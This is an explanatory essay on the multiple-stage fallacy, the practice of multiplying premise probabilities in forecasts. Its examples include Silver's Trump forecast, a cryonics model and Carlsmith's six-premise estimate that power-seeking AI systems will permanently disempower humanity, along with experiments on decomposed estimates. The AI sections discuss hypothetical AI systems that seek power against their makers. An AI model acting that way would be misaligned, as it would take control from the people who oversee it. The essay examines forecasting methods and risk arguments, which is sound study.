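# Defenses of breaking an argument into premises despite the multiple-stage fallacy

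## What is the multiple-stage fallacy?

The multiple-stage fallacy is an alleged error in which a forecaster lists many claims that a conclusion supposedly needs, gives each a probability that is somewhat too low, and multiplies the probabilities. The conclusion then looks far less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and the dangers of artificial intelligence, described the error under that name in 2016. His main example was a forecast about Donald Trump.

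He was attacking the common habit of breaking a question into parts when it is too big to answer by feel. Here, each resulting claim is called a premise, and the ordered list of premises with their probabilities is called a chain. The product is the result of multiplying those probabilities. The obvious alternative is a direct estimate, a single probability for the conclusion as a whole, made without multiplying.

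Most people who defend breaking an argument into premises grant that multiplying the premises' probabilities can give too low an estimate, but they think the premises are worth writing down anyway. Whether they are right depends partly on why the estimate is too low. This section starts with the arithmetic, which nobody disputes.

### The chain rule

Suppose Maya hopes to go camping next weekend. She will go only if Saturday is dry, Sunday is dry and her friend Tom comes along. Out of 100 weekends like this one, 60 have a dry Saturday. Dry weather tends to last, so Sunday is also dry on 48 of those 60. Tom hates rain but likes camping, and he says yes on 36 of those 48, so Maya's chance of going is 36%.

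Sunday's figure here is 48 out of 60, or 80%. That is a conditional probability: the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. In symbols, P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A). Multiply both sides by P(A) and you get P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Doing the same again for a third claim gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

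For Maya, that is 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.36. The rule works for any number of claims on any subject, even if the claims depend on one another, as long as each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier claims being true.

Now suppose that Maya forgets this. Across all weekends, Sunday is dry 60% of the time and Tom says yes 50% of the time. She multiplies 60%, 60% and 50% and gets 18%, which is half the right answer. Her figure is too low because she ignored how each premise, if true, makes the next more likely. Ignoring a connection can also make her too hopeful, as it would if she needed a free pitch and dry weekends filled the campsite. In the forecasts that critics complain about, though, the premises mostly support each other, so the mistake makes the answer too low.

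### Silver's six stages

In August 2015, Donald Trump was leading the polls for the Republican presidential nomination. Nate Silver, the founder of the statistics site FiveThirtyEight, thought the lead would not last. He described six stages that Trump would have to survive: the early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame in which the party's leaders might try to stop him. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each stage and multiplied the six chances together to get 1.6%, which he reported as 2%. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reproduces the passage where he explains this estimate.

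Trump won the nomination, but that alone does not refute the forecast, since things with a 2% chance do happen, as the statistician Peter Bruce points out in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* Betting prices from the middle of the race are stronger evidence against it. By late March 2016 Trump had got through the first four stages, and Silver's figures for the remaining two imply a 25% chance of winning. Political Wire's *Trump Has to Win on First Ballot* (2016) quotes Silver himself as saying that prices at Betfair, a betting exchange, put Trump's chance at about 70% in late March and 56% at the start of April.

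Silver did not trust those prices, and he had a point. The same market implied a 63% chance that the party's convention would need more than one ballot. So at most 37 of Trump's 56 percentage points could come from winning on the first ballot, and at least 19 had to come from winning a contested convention. The prices therefore implied at least a 30% chance of his winning a contested convention, where the party's leaders would be working against him. But even if Trump had no chance at a contested convention, an assumption that favors Silver, the market's figures would still allow him up to a 37% chance of the nomination, so the 25% looks low.

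In *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Taeer Bar-Yam (2016), of the New England Complex Systems Institute, blame the low estimate of Trump's chances on an assumption that the stages were independent. They argue that passing one stage makes passing the next more likely, because the same strengths help a candidate at every stage and because winning builds momentum. They also test whether the estimate is consistent. All 17 original candidates faced hurdles much like Trump's. If each candidate's chances were those of winning six coin flips, each would have less than a 2% chance of the nomination, and the whole field's chances would add up to only about 27%, even though somebody has to be the nominee.

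The consistency test shows that 50% per stage cannot be a sensible default for every candidate. It shows less about Trump, because Silver had argued that Trump was unusually unreliable from the party's point of view and unusually hard to elect. The charge that Silver treated the stages as independent also seems too quick. He wrote of surviving each *subsequent* stage, and a candidate reaches the fourth only by surviving the first three. On that reading, his six figures were already conditional probabilities, so multiplying them was valid. It remains doubtful whether 50% was a believable figure for a candidate who had survived the earlier stages.

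Yudkowsky suggests that Silver was probably picturing the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring. He argues that Silver should have pictured a Trump who had by then beaten everyone's expectations for months, and considered what those months would have taught Silver about Republican voters. Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes this diagnosis at length.

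Silver came to think that his number had been somewhat too low. The MetaFilter post *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as saying that May that 2% or 5% was a mistake, but 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. Six equal stages multiply to about 2% if each is 50%, to 10% if each is about 68%, and to 15% if each is about 73%. So the forecast Silver regretted and the ones he would have stood by differ by roughly 20 percentage points per stage, on questions where few people could say with any confidence whether 50% or 70% was the better answer.

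Yudkowsky concluded much more broadly that if someone as good as Silver could not make the method work, other people should not try. He said he had never reasoned this way himself and called the approach doomed. jefftk, whose chain Yudkowsky had cited as a second and worse example, disagreed.

### How the product comes out too low

Yudkowsky's first complaint is that forecasters don't update enough when they suppose that earlier stages have succeeded. In the simplest version of this mistake, the forecaster multiplies unconditional probabilities, as Maya did. A forecaster who knows the chain rule can avoid that and still update too little, because it is hard to change your mind enough about something you have only imagined. A skeptic asked in 2015 to suppose that Trump wins the first four stages will tend to treat the wins as luck and keep the same view of the race, whereas someone who sees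 the wins happen concludes that this view was wrong. jefftk accepts that this is a real weakness of chains and a reason to take their results less seriously.

The remedy in principle is to ask what sort of world would make the earlier premises true, and then judge how likely the next premise would be in that world. This gets harder as the chain gets longer, because by the sixth premise the forecaster has to imagine having been surprised five times.

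Another complaint is that chains leave out alternative paths, in which the conclusion comes true even though a premise is false. For example, Maya might borrow a camper van and go in the rain. Yudkowsky did not think this mattered much in Silver's case. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam give it more weight, and object that losing at one of the six stages need not have ended Trump's campaign.

With alternative paths in play, the product answers a narrower question than the one the forecaster set out to answer. The probability of any conclusion splits into two parts:

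P(conclusion) = P(conclusion, and every premise true) + P(conclusion, and at least one premise false)

A conclusion's probability is the sum of two parts, the probability that it is true and every premise holds, and the probability that it is true even though some premise fails. If the premises together guarantee the conclusion, the first part equals the product of the premises' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier premises. The second part cannot be negative, so the product is a lower bound. The conclusion is more probable than the product if it has any chance of coming true another way, and the two are equal only if every premise is necessary. A forecaster who overestimates the premises' probabilities can still end up with a "lower bound" above the conclusion's true probability.

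Another problem is that, in Yudkowsky's words, "People have tendencies to assign middle-tending probabilities." Few of us like to say 95% about anything contested. This reluctance does modest harm to a single estimate, but the error compounds when estimates are multiplied. If six premises each deserve 95%, their product is about 74%. A cautious forecaster who never goes above 80%, and so gives each premise 80%, would get about 26%. An error of 15 points on each premise is enough to make a likely conclusion seem unlikely.

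The error grows with the number of premises. If twelve premises each deserve 95%, their product is about 54%, but a cautious forecaster who assigns each only 80% gets about 7%. The chain rule doesn't cause this error. If a premise that deserves 95% is split into two equally probable parts, each part deserves about 97.5%, and the product stays the same. A consistent forecaster therefore gets the same answer however finely she divides the argument. The forecaster who stops at 80% lowers her answer by a fifth with each premise she adds.

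People who have read some psychology may be more prone to the multiple-stage fallacy. They have learned that claims made with 90% confidence tend to come true less than 90% of the time, so they treat a 90% estimate as a sign of arrogance. They also know about the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating a detailed story as more probable than one of its parts, and listing many premises seems like a way to avoid it. But high probabilities are sometimes right. In late March 2016, with two stages to go, Trump was priced at about 70% to win the Republican nomination. That price required a probability of something like 80% for winning enough delegates and 90% for then getting through the convention.

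Yudkowsky warns that a motivated skeptic, who wants the answer to be low, will be tempted to list more stages. Every added premise can be reasonable and every probability can look moderate, while the product approaches zero. This can also happen without bad faith. jefftk wanted cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) to work, and he built a chain of probabilities to decide whether to sign up. His first version included so many catch-all entries for things going wrong that "other reasons" alone came to a 75% chance of failure. He fixed it after a reader pointed it out.

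The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that someone who favors a conclusion can make it seem too likely by listing many separate ways it could happen, any one of which would be enough. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If each route really deserved 1%, the true figure would be just under 10%. The bias appears wherever someone combines many small judgments that all err in the same direction, and the structure of the argument determines whether the total is too low or too high.

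### Carlsmith's six premises

Silver's chain was a paragraph in a news article. The best-known chain built carefully and with the fallacy in mind is an estimate of the risk from advanced AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Several reviewers later assigned their own probabilities to the same premises, which makes the estimate unusually useful for comparison.

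Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates how likely it is that AI systems will seize power from humans by 2070 and thereby cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that destroys humanity's prospects or drastically and permanently reduces them. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; that make plans and carry them out; and that understand, with reasonable accuracy, how gaining power over people would affect those plans. His argument has the following premises, with each probability conditional on the premises above it.

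| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
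| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reports the result as about 5% but cautions against giving the figure much weight. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

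He cites Yudkowsky on the multiple-stage fallacy and warns that his own chain of premises may suffer from it. Partly to check whether the number of premises was affecting the answer, he rewrote the argument with three premises instead of six. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is weak evidence, as he more or less admits, because he had been thinking in terms of the six premises for a long time and was trying to make the two versions agree.

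He says explicitly that 5% is a lower bound, because it leaves out alternative paths. Someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. A developer might accidentally deploy a system that did not look attractive to deploy. Systems that don't fully meet his three conditions might still seek power. To cover such cases he would add "a percentage point or two", an adjustment he calls especially unprincipled.

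This small adjustment assumes that catastrophe is rare when a premise is false. If the product is 5%, then at least one premise is false in the other 95% of cases. Adding one or two points means that a catastrophe of this kind happens in only one or two out of every hundred of those cases. That low rate fits Carlsmith's statement that he would feel much less worried if he learned that a premise was false. But if the true rate were five in a hundred, the total would be close to 10%, and the alternative paths would account for almost as much of the risk as the six premises do.

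Five of the six figures in the chain lie between 40% and 80%, a pattern Yudkowsky tells readers to distrust. It could reflect the pull toward the middle or honest uncertainty about hard questions, and we can't tell which from the figures alone. If the pull had made each of those five figures ten percentage points too low, correcting them and leaving the last at 95% would raise the product from 5% to 12%.

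These numbers are Carlsmith's estimates from the spring of 2021 and are out of date. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate from 5% to above 10%. In November 2025, as he was about to join the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith (2025) wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That statement has no end date and does not mention the six premises, so it is not strictly comparable with the 5%, and it does not show which premises he had come to find more likely.

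## Why keep the premises if the product may be too low?

Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy when he multiplied his six probabilities. Someone defending that choice might claim that the product is fairly accurate, or at least more accurate than a direct estimate would have been. Or they might claim only that the premises are worth writing down, even if the product is wrong. People on both sides confuse these claims. Critics treat a flaw in the product as a reason to discard the premises, while defenders cite the usefulness of the premises as support for the product.

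### What a direct estimate can hide

Carlsmith's defense is one sentence and a footnote. He points out that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, "risks hiding conjunctiveness, too". A conclusion is conjunctive if it needs several things to be true at once.

This can happen with Carlsmith's own three-premise version, whose last premise is that deployed systems will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe. A reader could easily give that premise a single probability without noticing that it combines three claims from the longer version: some systems seek power and do enormous damage, this grows until humanity has permanently lost control, and the loss is a catastrophe. Carlsmith gave those claims 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 25%. He gave the combined premise 20%, but he was used to thinking about its parts. A reader who had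 never seen the parts might picture an AI system misbehaving badly, find that quite likely, and say 50%.

So a direct estimate can be too high for a reason that a list of premises would expose. We can't infer from this how often it happens. Someone who gives a direct estimate may have thought hard about everything the conclusion requires.

Carlsmith adds in a footnote that a possible bias in one method does not show that another method is better. This is correct, but it is as good a defense of direct estimates as of chains. We should prefer whichever method typically has the smaller errors. For example, if chains typically come out at half the true figure and direct estimates at three times the true figure, we should prefer chains. Only experiments that compare the two methods could show which has the smaller errors.

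He also says that some things do require many conditions. I think this is the hardest part of the defense to deny, and it counts against Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way.

A forecaster who refused on principle to multiply would overrate plans that depend on a dozen things going right. Carlsmith suggests that splitting his six premises into many more might be valuable because it could reveal further conditions hidden in them, though he did not try it. But a forecaster who is reluctant to assign high probabilities would also get a lower product from the longer list, which could make the estimate less accurate.

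### The cryonics model

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky calls jefftk's cryonics page an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. He accuses jefftk of multiplying the wrong probabilities and ignoring alternative paths. jefftk replied to each point.

He had in fact multiplied conditional probabilities, and had explained this in a footnote. For example, the company storing the bodies is more likely to go out of business if society collapses, so his figure for the company was the chance that it fails even though society survives. He had also tried to judge the later steps by imagining that the earlier ones had succeeded. His model assumed that future technicians would scan a frozen brain and run it as a computer simulation. He thought it unlikely that this would be too expensive, because a civilization able to do it at all would very probably have cheap, powerful computers.

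jefftk asked which alternative paths he was supposed to have missed. Doctors might revive the body itself, but he put that below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect tissue during freezing are so toxic. Other people had suggested that someone in another universe might copy the frozen person, which he thought even less likely. Since there was one main route to success, a chain was a reasonable model.

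That answers the charges as Yudkowsky made them, but the product may still be too low. One commenter under his post noted that jefftk's figures implied only about a 3% chance that everything would go well up to and including storage. If it did all go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become big and successful, and that would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for reading information out of a frozen brain. The commenter thought that nine out of ten of the later chances of failure would then be lower. The model had around 30 entries, and it is hard to revise each one in light of all the surprises before it.

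jefftk also defended the method in general. People who estimate something large and uncertain have little to go on, he argued, and listing the steps makes them think it through. It also helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own projects to go more smoothly than similar projects usually do. His evidence that chains work was the sales funnel, which businesses use to predict how many visitors will become customers.

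An online shop might find that 10% of visitors put something in their basket, 40% of those go to the checkout, and 75% of those pay, so 3% of all visitors buy. jefftk says estimating in stages like this does much better than guessing the overall rate, though he gives no figures.

But the shop gets its 75% by counting people who reached the checkout, and those people are unusually keen to buy. Nobody has ever revived a frozen person, so jefftk had to imagine every late step in his model. The analogy is therefore weakest for the late steps, where Yudkowsky's complaint is strongest.

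### The "multiple stage fallacy fallacy"

Some defenders joke about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. The rule always holds, so any fault lies in how a forecaster uses it, and anyone who alleges the fallacy should be able to say which premise is wrong and why. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post similarly complained that the name leaves it unclear whether the fallacy is breaking an event into stages or making particular mistakes while doing so.

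The reply is effective against people who dismiss a chain of premises without examining it, but it doesn't show that a particular chain is sound. A forecaster's assurance that the probabilities are conditional doesn't show this either.

The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave that assurance when reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He multiplied the probabilities of five stages and got a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) would kill everyone or permanently take control. He knew about the fallacy, but said that he was explicitly conditioning on the earlier stages and that "errors are possible in both directions". *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replies that telling yourself you are conditioning does not mean you have avoided the fallacy.

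Two of the five figures show how the product could be too low. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 70% chance that ordinary training will prevent catastrophic misalignment. If it doesn't, he gives a 70% chance that more sophisticated methods will. But if ordinary training has failed, the problem is probably harder than he expected, which makes the other methods less likely to work too. Lowering their chance of success from 70% to 50% would raise his final answer from 2.6% to 4.3%. Perhaps his second 70% already allows for this. We can't tell from the figure alone, but because he stated it separately, we can ask him whether it does.

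### The 2021 forum exchange

Carlsmith (2021) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, to comment on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Several replies were about his method.

Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote on April 30 that a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 means 95% confidence that there won't be one, which struck him as far too confident. To him, the world looked like one where the catastrophe would happen unless something surprising prevented it. He asked what the world would have to look like to support a higher probability if the present evidence supported only about 6%. He accepted that a careful study can properly reach a low probability when a claim requires many unlikely things, but his first guess was that he and Carlsmith disagreed because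 of the multiple-stage fallacy.

Bensinger worried more broadly that effective altruists kept publishing low estimates of the risk from AI. In 2017 the careers organization 80,000 Hours had put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at between 1% and 10%. Bensinger believed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organizations would put the chance of a permanent, drastic loss above 10%. Rohin Shah, another commenter, doubted this and offered to bet on it. After a survey of researchers, Ryan Carey said that the public estimates, including Carlsmith's, were roughly 3%, while safety researchers' estimates were roughly 30%. Carey thought both groups were biased, since low numbers protect the credibility of those who publish them and people who go into AI safety are already worried about AI.

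This is some evidence that the public numbers were low, but it is poor evidence against chains of premises. Bensinger did not show that 80,000 Hours got its range by multiplying premises, and his own explanation was largely that people don't want to sound alarmist. That reluctance would lower a direct estimate too.

Carlsmith answered the question about evidence with an analogy to Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. Even if Bob's next prediction is about to come true, the world might look just as it does now, and giving that prediction a low probability would still be reasonable. The analogy shows that a sensible method can give a low probability to something that then happens. It doesn't show that 5% was sensible for AI takeover, because there is no track record like Bob's to base that number on.

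Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered a better reason to start low. Most events as specific as "humans build an AI that permanently disempowers them" never happen, so a high probability has to come from a good argument. That argument requires that people be able to build such a system, that they choose to, and that it turn against them despite their strong incentive to prevent it. But Christiano added that in some cases one cause explains several steps together, as when competent people are trying hard to make a project succeed. A forecaster should then estimate how hard and how well they are trying, and would be wrong to treat the steps as independent.

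Ben Pace objected to chains for a different reason. He could not think of a case where a six-step probabilistic argument had produced great insight. He contrasted Carlsmith's approach with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, which is to take one simple argument and examine it from every side until it fails or leads to a surprising conclusion. Pace suspected that attaching probabilities to the steps, instead of trying to make the argument deductive, had removed most of the tools that keep Bostrom from going wrong.

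He did not list those tools, but one of them is surely the counterexample. A single clear exception refutes a philosopher's claim that something always follows, but not a forecaster's claim that it follows with 40% probability, which already allows for exceptions. Giving up that test is a real loss, but a valid deductive argument is only as certain as its premises, and when those are guesses about the coming decades, someone still has to estimate how likely they are. Carlsmith made much the same point in his May 7 reply, where he said that a view of the world can be perfectly consistent and still be improbable.

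In reply to Pace, Gregory Lewis turned from whether the method gives insight to whether it makes forecasts more accurate. He wrote that good forecasters often break questions into steps, although the longest chain he remembered using had four. He thought this worked in geopolitics because people overestimate the chance of dramatic events. They hear of a clash between two countries and predict war, and considering the steps in between lowers their forecast. A comment quoted under Yudkowsky's post recalls that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, used the method all the time.

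These are recollections, and good forecasters might succeed for other reasons. Lewis's explanation also applies only to people whose forecasts start too high, because the method helps by lowering them. Bensinger thought that published forecasts about AI started too low, and if he was right, the method would make them worse.

Carlsmith told Pace that he was aiming less for great insight than to set out an argument that many people already took seriously, with figures that others could dispute in more detail than a phrase like "significant probability". He thought that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* could also be read as an argument in many steps, but without numbers, so readers have to guess how likely Bostrom thinks disaster is. He predicted that most people who rejected his 5% would reject his probabilities for the premises or have other paths to catastrophe in mind, and he doubted that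 many would accept his figures and object only to multiplying them.

Pace replied the next day that he had overestimated how much weight Carlsmith put on the numbers. He had more to say about the method but no time to write it. Carlsmith had conceded that great insight might call for a different method, and he had not given the example Pace asked for, a celebrated piece of work that assigned probabilities to its steps.

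### Listing too many paths

Good forecasters also make the reverse error, listing so many separate paths to an outcome that it looks too likely. Molly Hickman, an experienced forecaster and an analyst at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes making it in *How Not To Predict The Future*. In September 2022 she had to estimate the chance that Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. She listed ways he might leave the job, such as dying, taking a different title, losing a power struggle or deciding to retire. She gave each a small probability, worked out the chance that none of them would happen, and forecast a 72% chance that he would stay. The crowd on the same forecasting platform was at 94%.

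Xi kept his job, the outcome Hickman had called more likely, so the result alone doesn't show that her forecast was bad. She still thinks it was. She explains that it is easy to keep thinking of new ways he could leave office, but very hard to tell how unlikely each one is. Hardly anyone has a feel for the difference between a 1% chance and a 0.2% chance, yet it greatly changes the forecast. With 33 independent ways to leave office, Xi's chance of staying would be 72% if each had a 1% chance, and 94% if each had about a 0.2% chance.

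Hickman also blames herself for treating the exits as independent, since Xi could not both retire and be deposed. But that correction would have made her forecast worse. If each of the 33 exits has a 1% chance and no two can happen together, their chances add up to 33%, and Xi's chance of staying falls to 67%. Her main problem was the size of the small probabilities she gave the exits.

Her mistake can also be read as an ordinary multiple-stage fallacy about Xi staying in power, since to stay he must not die, be deposed, retire, and so on. Lewis had made the general point in the forum exchange that saying a conclusion needs five things is the same as saying that any of five failures would defeat it.

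Multiplying can exaggerate a danger as easily as it can understate one. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* gives an extreme example, in which humanity must survive each year of a century alongside superintelligent machines. A forecaster who knows nothing specific about any of those years might give humanity a 99% chance of surviving each one. Multiplied together, these give a 37% chance of surviving the century and a 63% chance of being wiped out. That result comes almost entirely from a number the forecaster chose for lack of a better one.

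### When the product is wrong

If lists of premises can mislead in either direction, we need separate evidence that their products are accurate. But written premises can be useful even when the product is wrong, and Carlsmith's change of mind, which Hickman quotes him describing, is a good example. Carlsmith had put 65% on the development of the relevant AI systems by 2070 and 5% on catastrophe. Dividing 5 by 65 gives about 8%, so he was committed to about a 92% chance that humanity would be all right if such systems arrived. When he imagined facing a machine better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he did not expect to feel nearly so confident, so he concluded that 5% was too low.

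Carlsmith could do that calculation because he had written the 65% down separately. With only a direct estimate of 5%, he would have had no record of how much of his optimism came from doubting that the machines would arrive and how much from expecting to handle them if they did. Still, writing down the premises was not enough to reveal the problem. He noticed it after he had published the report, when he asked himself how he would feel about the conclusion in a world where the first premise was true.

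Hickman thinks building a quantitative model is almost always worth the effort, even though her answers about AI risk differed almost tenfold depending on which of two models she used. She values the practice more than the results, because breaking questions up and committing to specific probabilities is how forecasters train their judgment. That benefit for the forecaster is plausible, but she supports it with experience rather than data.

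Readers may not get the same benefit, because a single number is much easier to remember than six premises and their caveats. Bensinger complained in 2021 that when writers publish cautious figures, readers anchor on the lowest one. Hickman's article gives Carlsmith's "final result" as 5% in the main text and mentions Carlsmith's revision only in a footnote. A forecaster who believes only that the premises are useful therefore has some reason to publish them without their product, or to put a direct estimate beside it.

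## Are multiplied estimates more accurate than direct ones?

Anyone who publishes the product of the premises' probabilities alongside the premises is at least hinting that it is a good estimate. Psychologists have compared multiplied estimates with direct ones since the 1970s, mostly by asking people about quantities such as the number of car accidents in a year. More recently, researchers have run related experiments on language models that forecast events. Multiplying sometimes made answers far better and sometimes far worse, and none of the experiments used an argument much like Carlsmith's.

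### Judging conjunctions by feel

Defenders of chains can point to good evidence that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), Bar-Hillel let people choose between two bets. One paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag that was 50% red. The other paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning is 0.9^7, or about 48%. They made the opposite mistake when the second bet was on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. Most people preferred the 50% bet, although the other wins 52% of the time.

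The usual explanation is that people start from the chance of a single draw and adjust too little. If so, someone who feels 90% sure of every step in a plan will be too confident in the plan as a whole. Multiplying corrects the mistake perfectly for the draws, but only because everyone knew what was in the bags, whereas a forecaster has to guess the chance of each step.

Professional forecasters also overestimate the probability of conjunctions. For *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman questioned people at a 1982 forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, but the second group's average estimate was 0.47%,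 compared with 0.14% for the first group.

This is a warning against judging a detailed story by how plausible it sounds. It applies less to direct estimates of a conclusion stated on its own. The first group may have estimated too low because they couldn't think of a reason for a break in relations. If so, hearing about Poland helped the second group.

To explain such effects in general, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed in *Support Theory* that people judge descriptions of events, so an event seems more likely when its description spells out what it includes. In one experiment, Stanford students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen American death had natural causes, and their average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. The true figure was above 90%, so listing the causes separately made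 the estimate more accurate. But listing unnatural causes separately also raised their total, which made that estimate less accurate.

A chain of premises lists the ways its conclusion can fail. Carlsmith's figures divide the 95% chance that some premise is false into a 35% chance that the first premise fails, a 13% chance that the first holds and the second fails, a 31% chance that the first failure comes at the third, and so on. If support theory applies, a forecaster who works through that list will think failure more likely than one who only asks whether humanity will keep control. But Carlsmith lumped the alternative paths together and added a percentage point or two for them. They might have seemed more likely if he had listed them one by one.

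So there is some reason to expect a multiplied estimate to be lower than a direct one. Testing which is more accurate requires questions with known answers.

### Breaking quantities into parts

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon gave 151 students questions whose answers the researchers could look up. About half the students answered directly. The others estimated parts of the answer, which the researchers then combined. For example, to estimate how many postcards Philadelphia high schools had sent in for a radio contest, these students estimated the area's population, the percentage in high school, the percentage of those students who took part, and the average number of cards each sent.

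The researchers made 13 comparisons across three groups of students, with up to five questions per group. Working in parts was significantly more accurate than guessing directly in nine comparisons and slightly less accurate in one. It helped most on the questions people knew least about. On American tobacco production, 64% of students who guessed directly were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of those who worked in parts.

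The researchers had chosen the parts and tried to pick ones that people knew something about. In a small side test, 11 students who devised their own parts for two questions did worse on both than 11 students who were given parts, though the differences could have been chance. This result matters for chains of premises because forecasters usually have to devise their own, but 22 students are too few to settle whether doing so makes estimates worse.

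MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that multiplying helps only when the answer is both very large and very uncertain. People have poor intuition for such numbers. They cite a misprint in the 1975 paper, which gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Other papers repeated the wrong figure without anyone questioning it.

In a 1988 experiment by MacGregor and others, direct estimates of six large, uncertain quantities were typically wrong by a factor of 99, while multiplied estimates were wrong by a factor of 3. For five more familiar quantities, such as the number of physicians, direct estimates were more accurate, with an error factor of 1.8 compared with 2.3 for multiplied ones.

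MacGregor and Armstrong then ran a new experiment with 280 people and ten quantities. The table shows the typical factor by which people's estimates were too high or too low, so 1 would be a perfect score.

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Multiplied estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the United States in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
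| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20 | 16 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The first six answers are in the millions or billions, and multiplying helped with five of them, though the gains for shoes and pants were small enough to be due to chance. The last four answers are below 5,000, and multiplying hurt with three of them. Only the result for immigrants was clearly worse, by a factor of nearly ten.

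For the large quantities, the median error factor fell from about 27 with direct estimates to about 8.5 with multiplied ones, a big improvement of roughly three times. MacGregor and Armstrong overstate this as roughly a twenty-fold improvement because they subtracted one error factor from the other for each question and took the median difference, which was 19.78.

They also explain why the estimate about immigrants went wrong. People disagreed about each part of the calculation as much as about the answer, so the parts were no easier to estimate, and the errors in the parts were not independent.

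### When errors cancel and when they compound

Errors in the estimates for different premises can offset one another. Suppose the correct probability for each of six premises is 70%, so the correct product is about 12%. A forecaster who is off by ten points on every premise still gets 11%, which is almost right, if she puts three at 60% and three at 80%. She gets 5% if she puts all six at 60%, and 26% if she puts them all at 80%.

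For random errors, a formula shows how much depends on their moving together. Let *s* be the typical proportional error in one premise's probability, *n* the number of premises, and *r* the correlation between the errors in any two premises. If the errors are fairly small, the typical proportional error in the product is about

s × √(n + n(n − 1)r)

With six premises, the product's error is about 2.4 times *s* if the errors are independent (*r* = 0), about 4.6 times *s* if *r* is 0.5, and 6 times *s* if the errors are perfectly correlated (*r* = 1). Multiplying six premises is therefore more accurate than estimating directly only if the direct estimate's error would be at least 2.4 times that of a typical premise, and often it would have to be much larger.

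A direct estimate of how many bushels of wheat the world grows could well be that noisy. This seems less likely for a direct estimate of AI risk by someone who has thought about the subject for years and finds the third premise about as puzzling as the conclusion.

In his 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor warned that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to correlated errors. The errors Yudkowsky complains about are correlated, since a forecaster who avoids high probabilities or updates too little on one premise will tend to do so on the others.

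People sometimes cite a more encouraging analysis by Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*. But it concerns a different calculation, in which the forecaster divides the future into cases and takes a weighted average. For example, the chance that a bill becomes law is

P(law) = P(law given that party A wins) × P(A wins) + P(law given that party B wins) × P(B wins)

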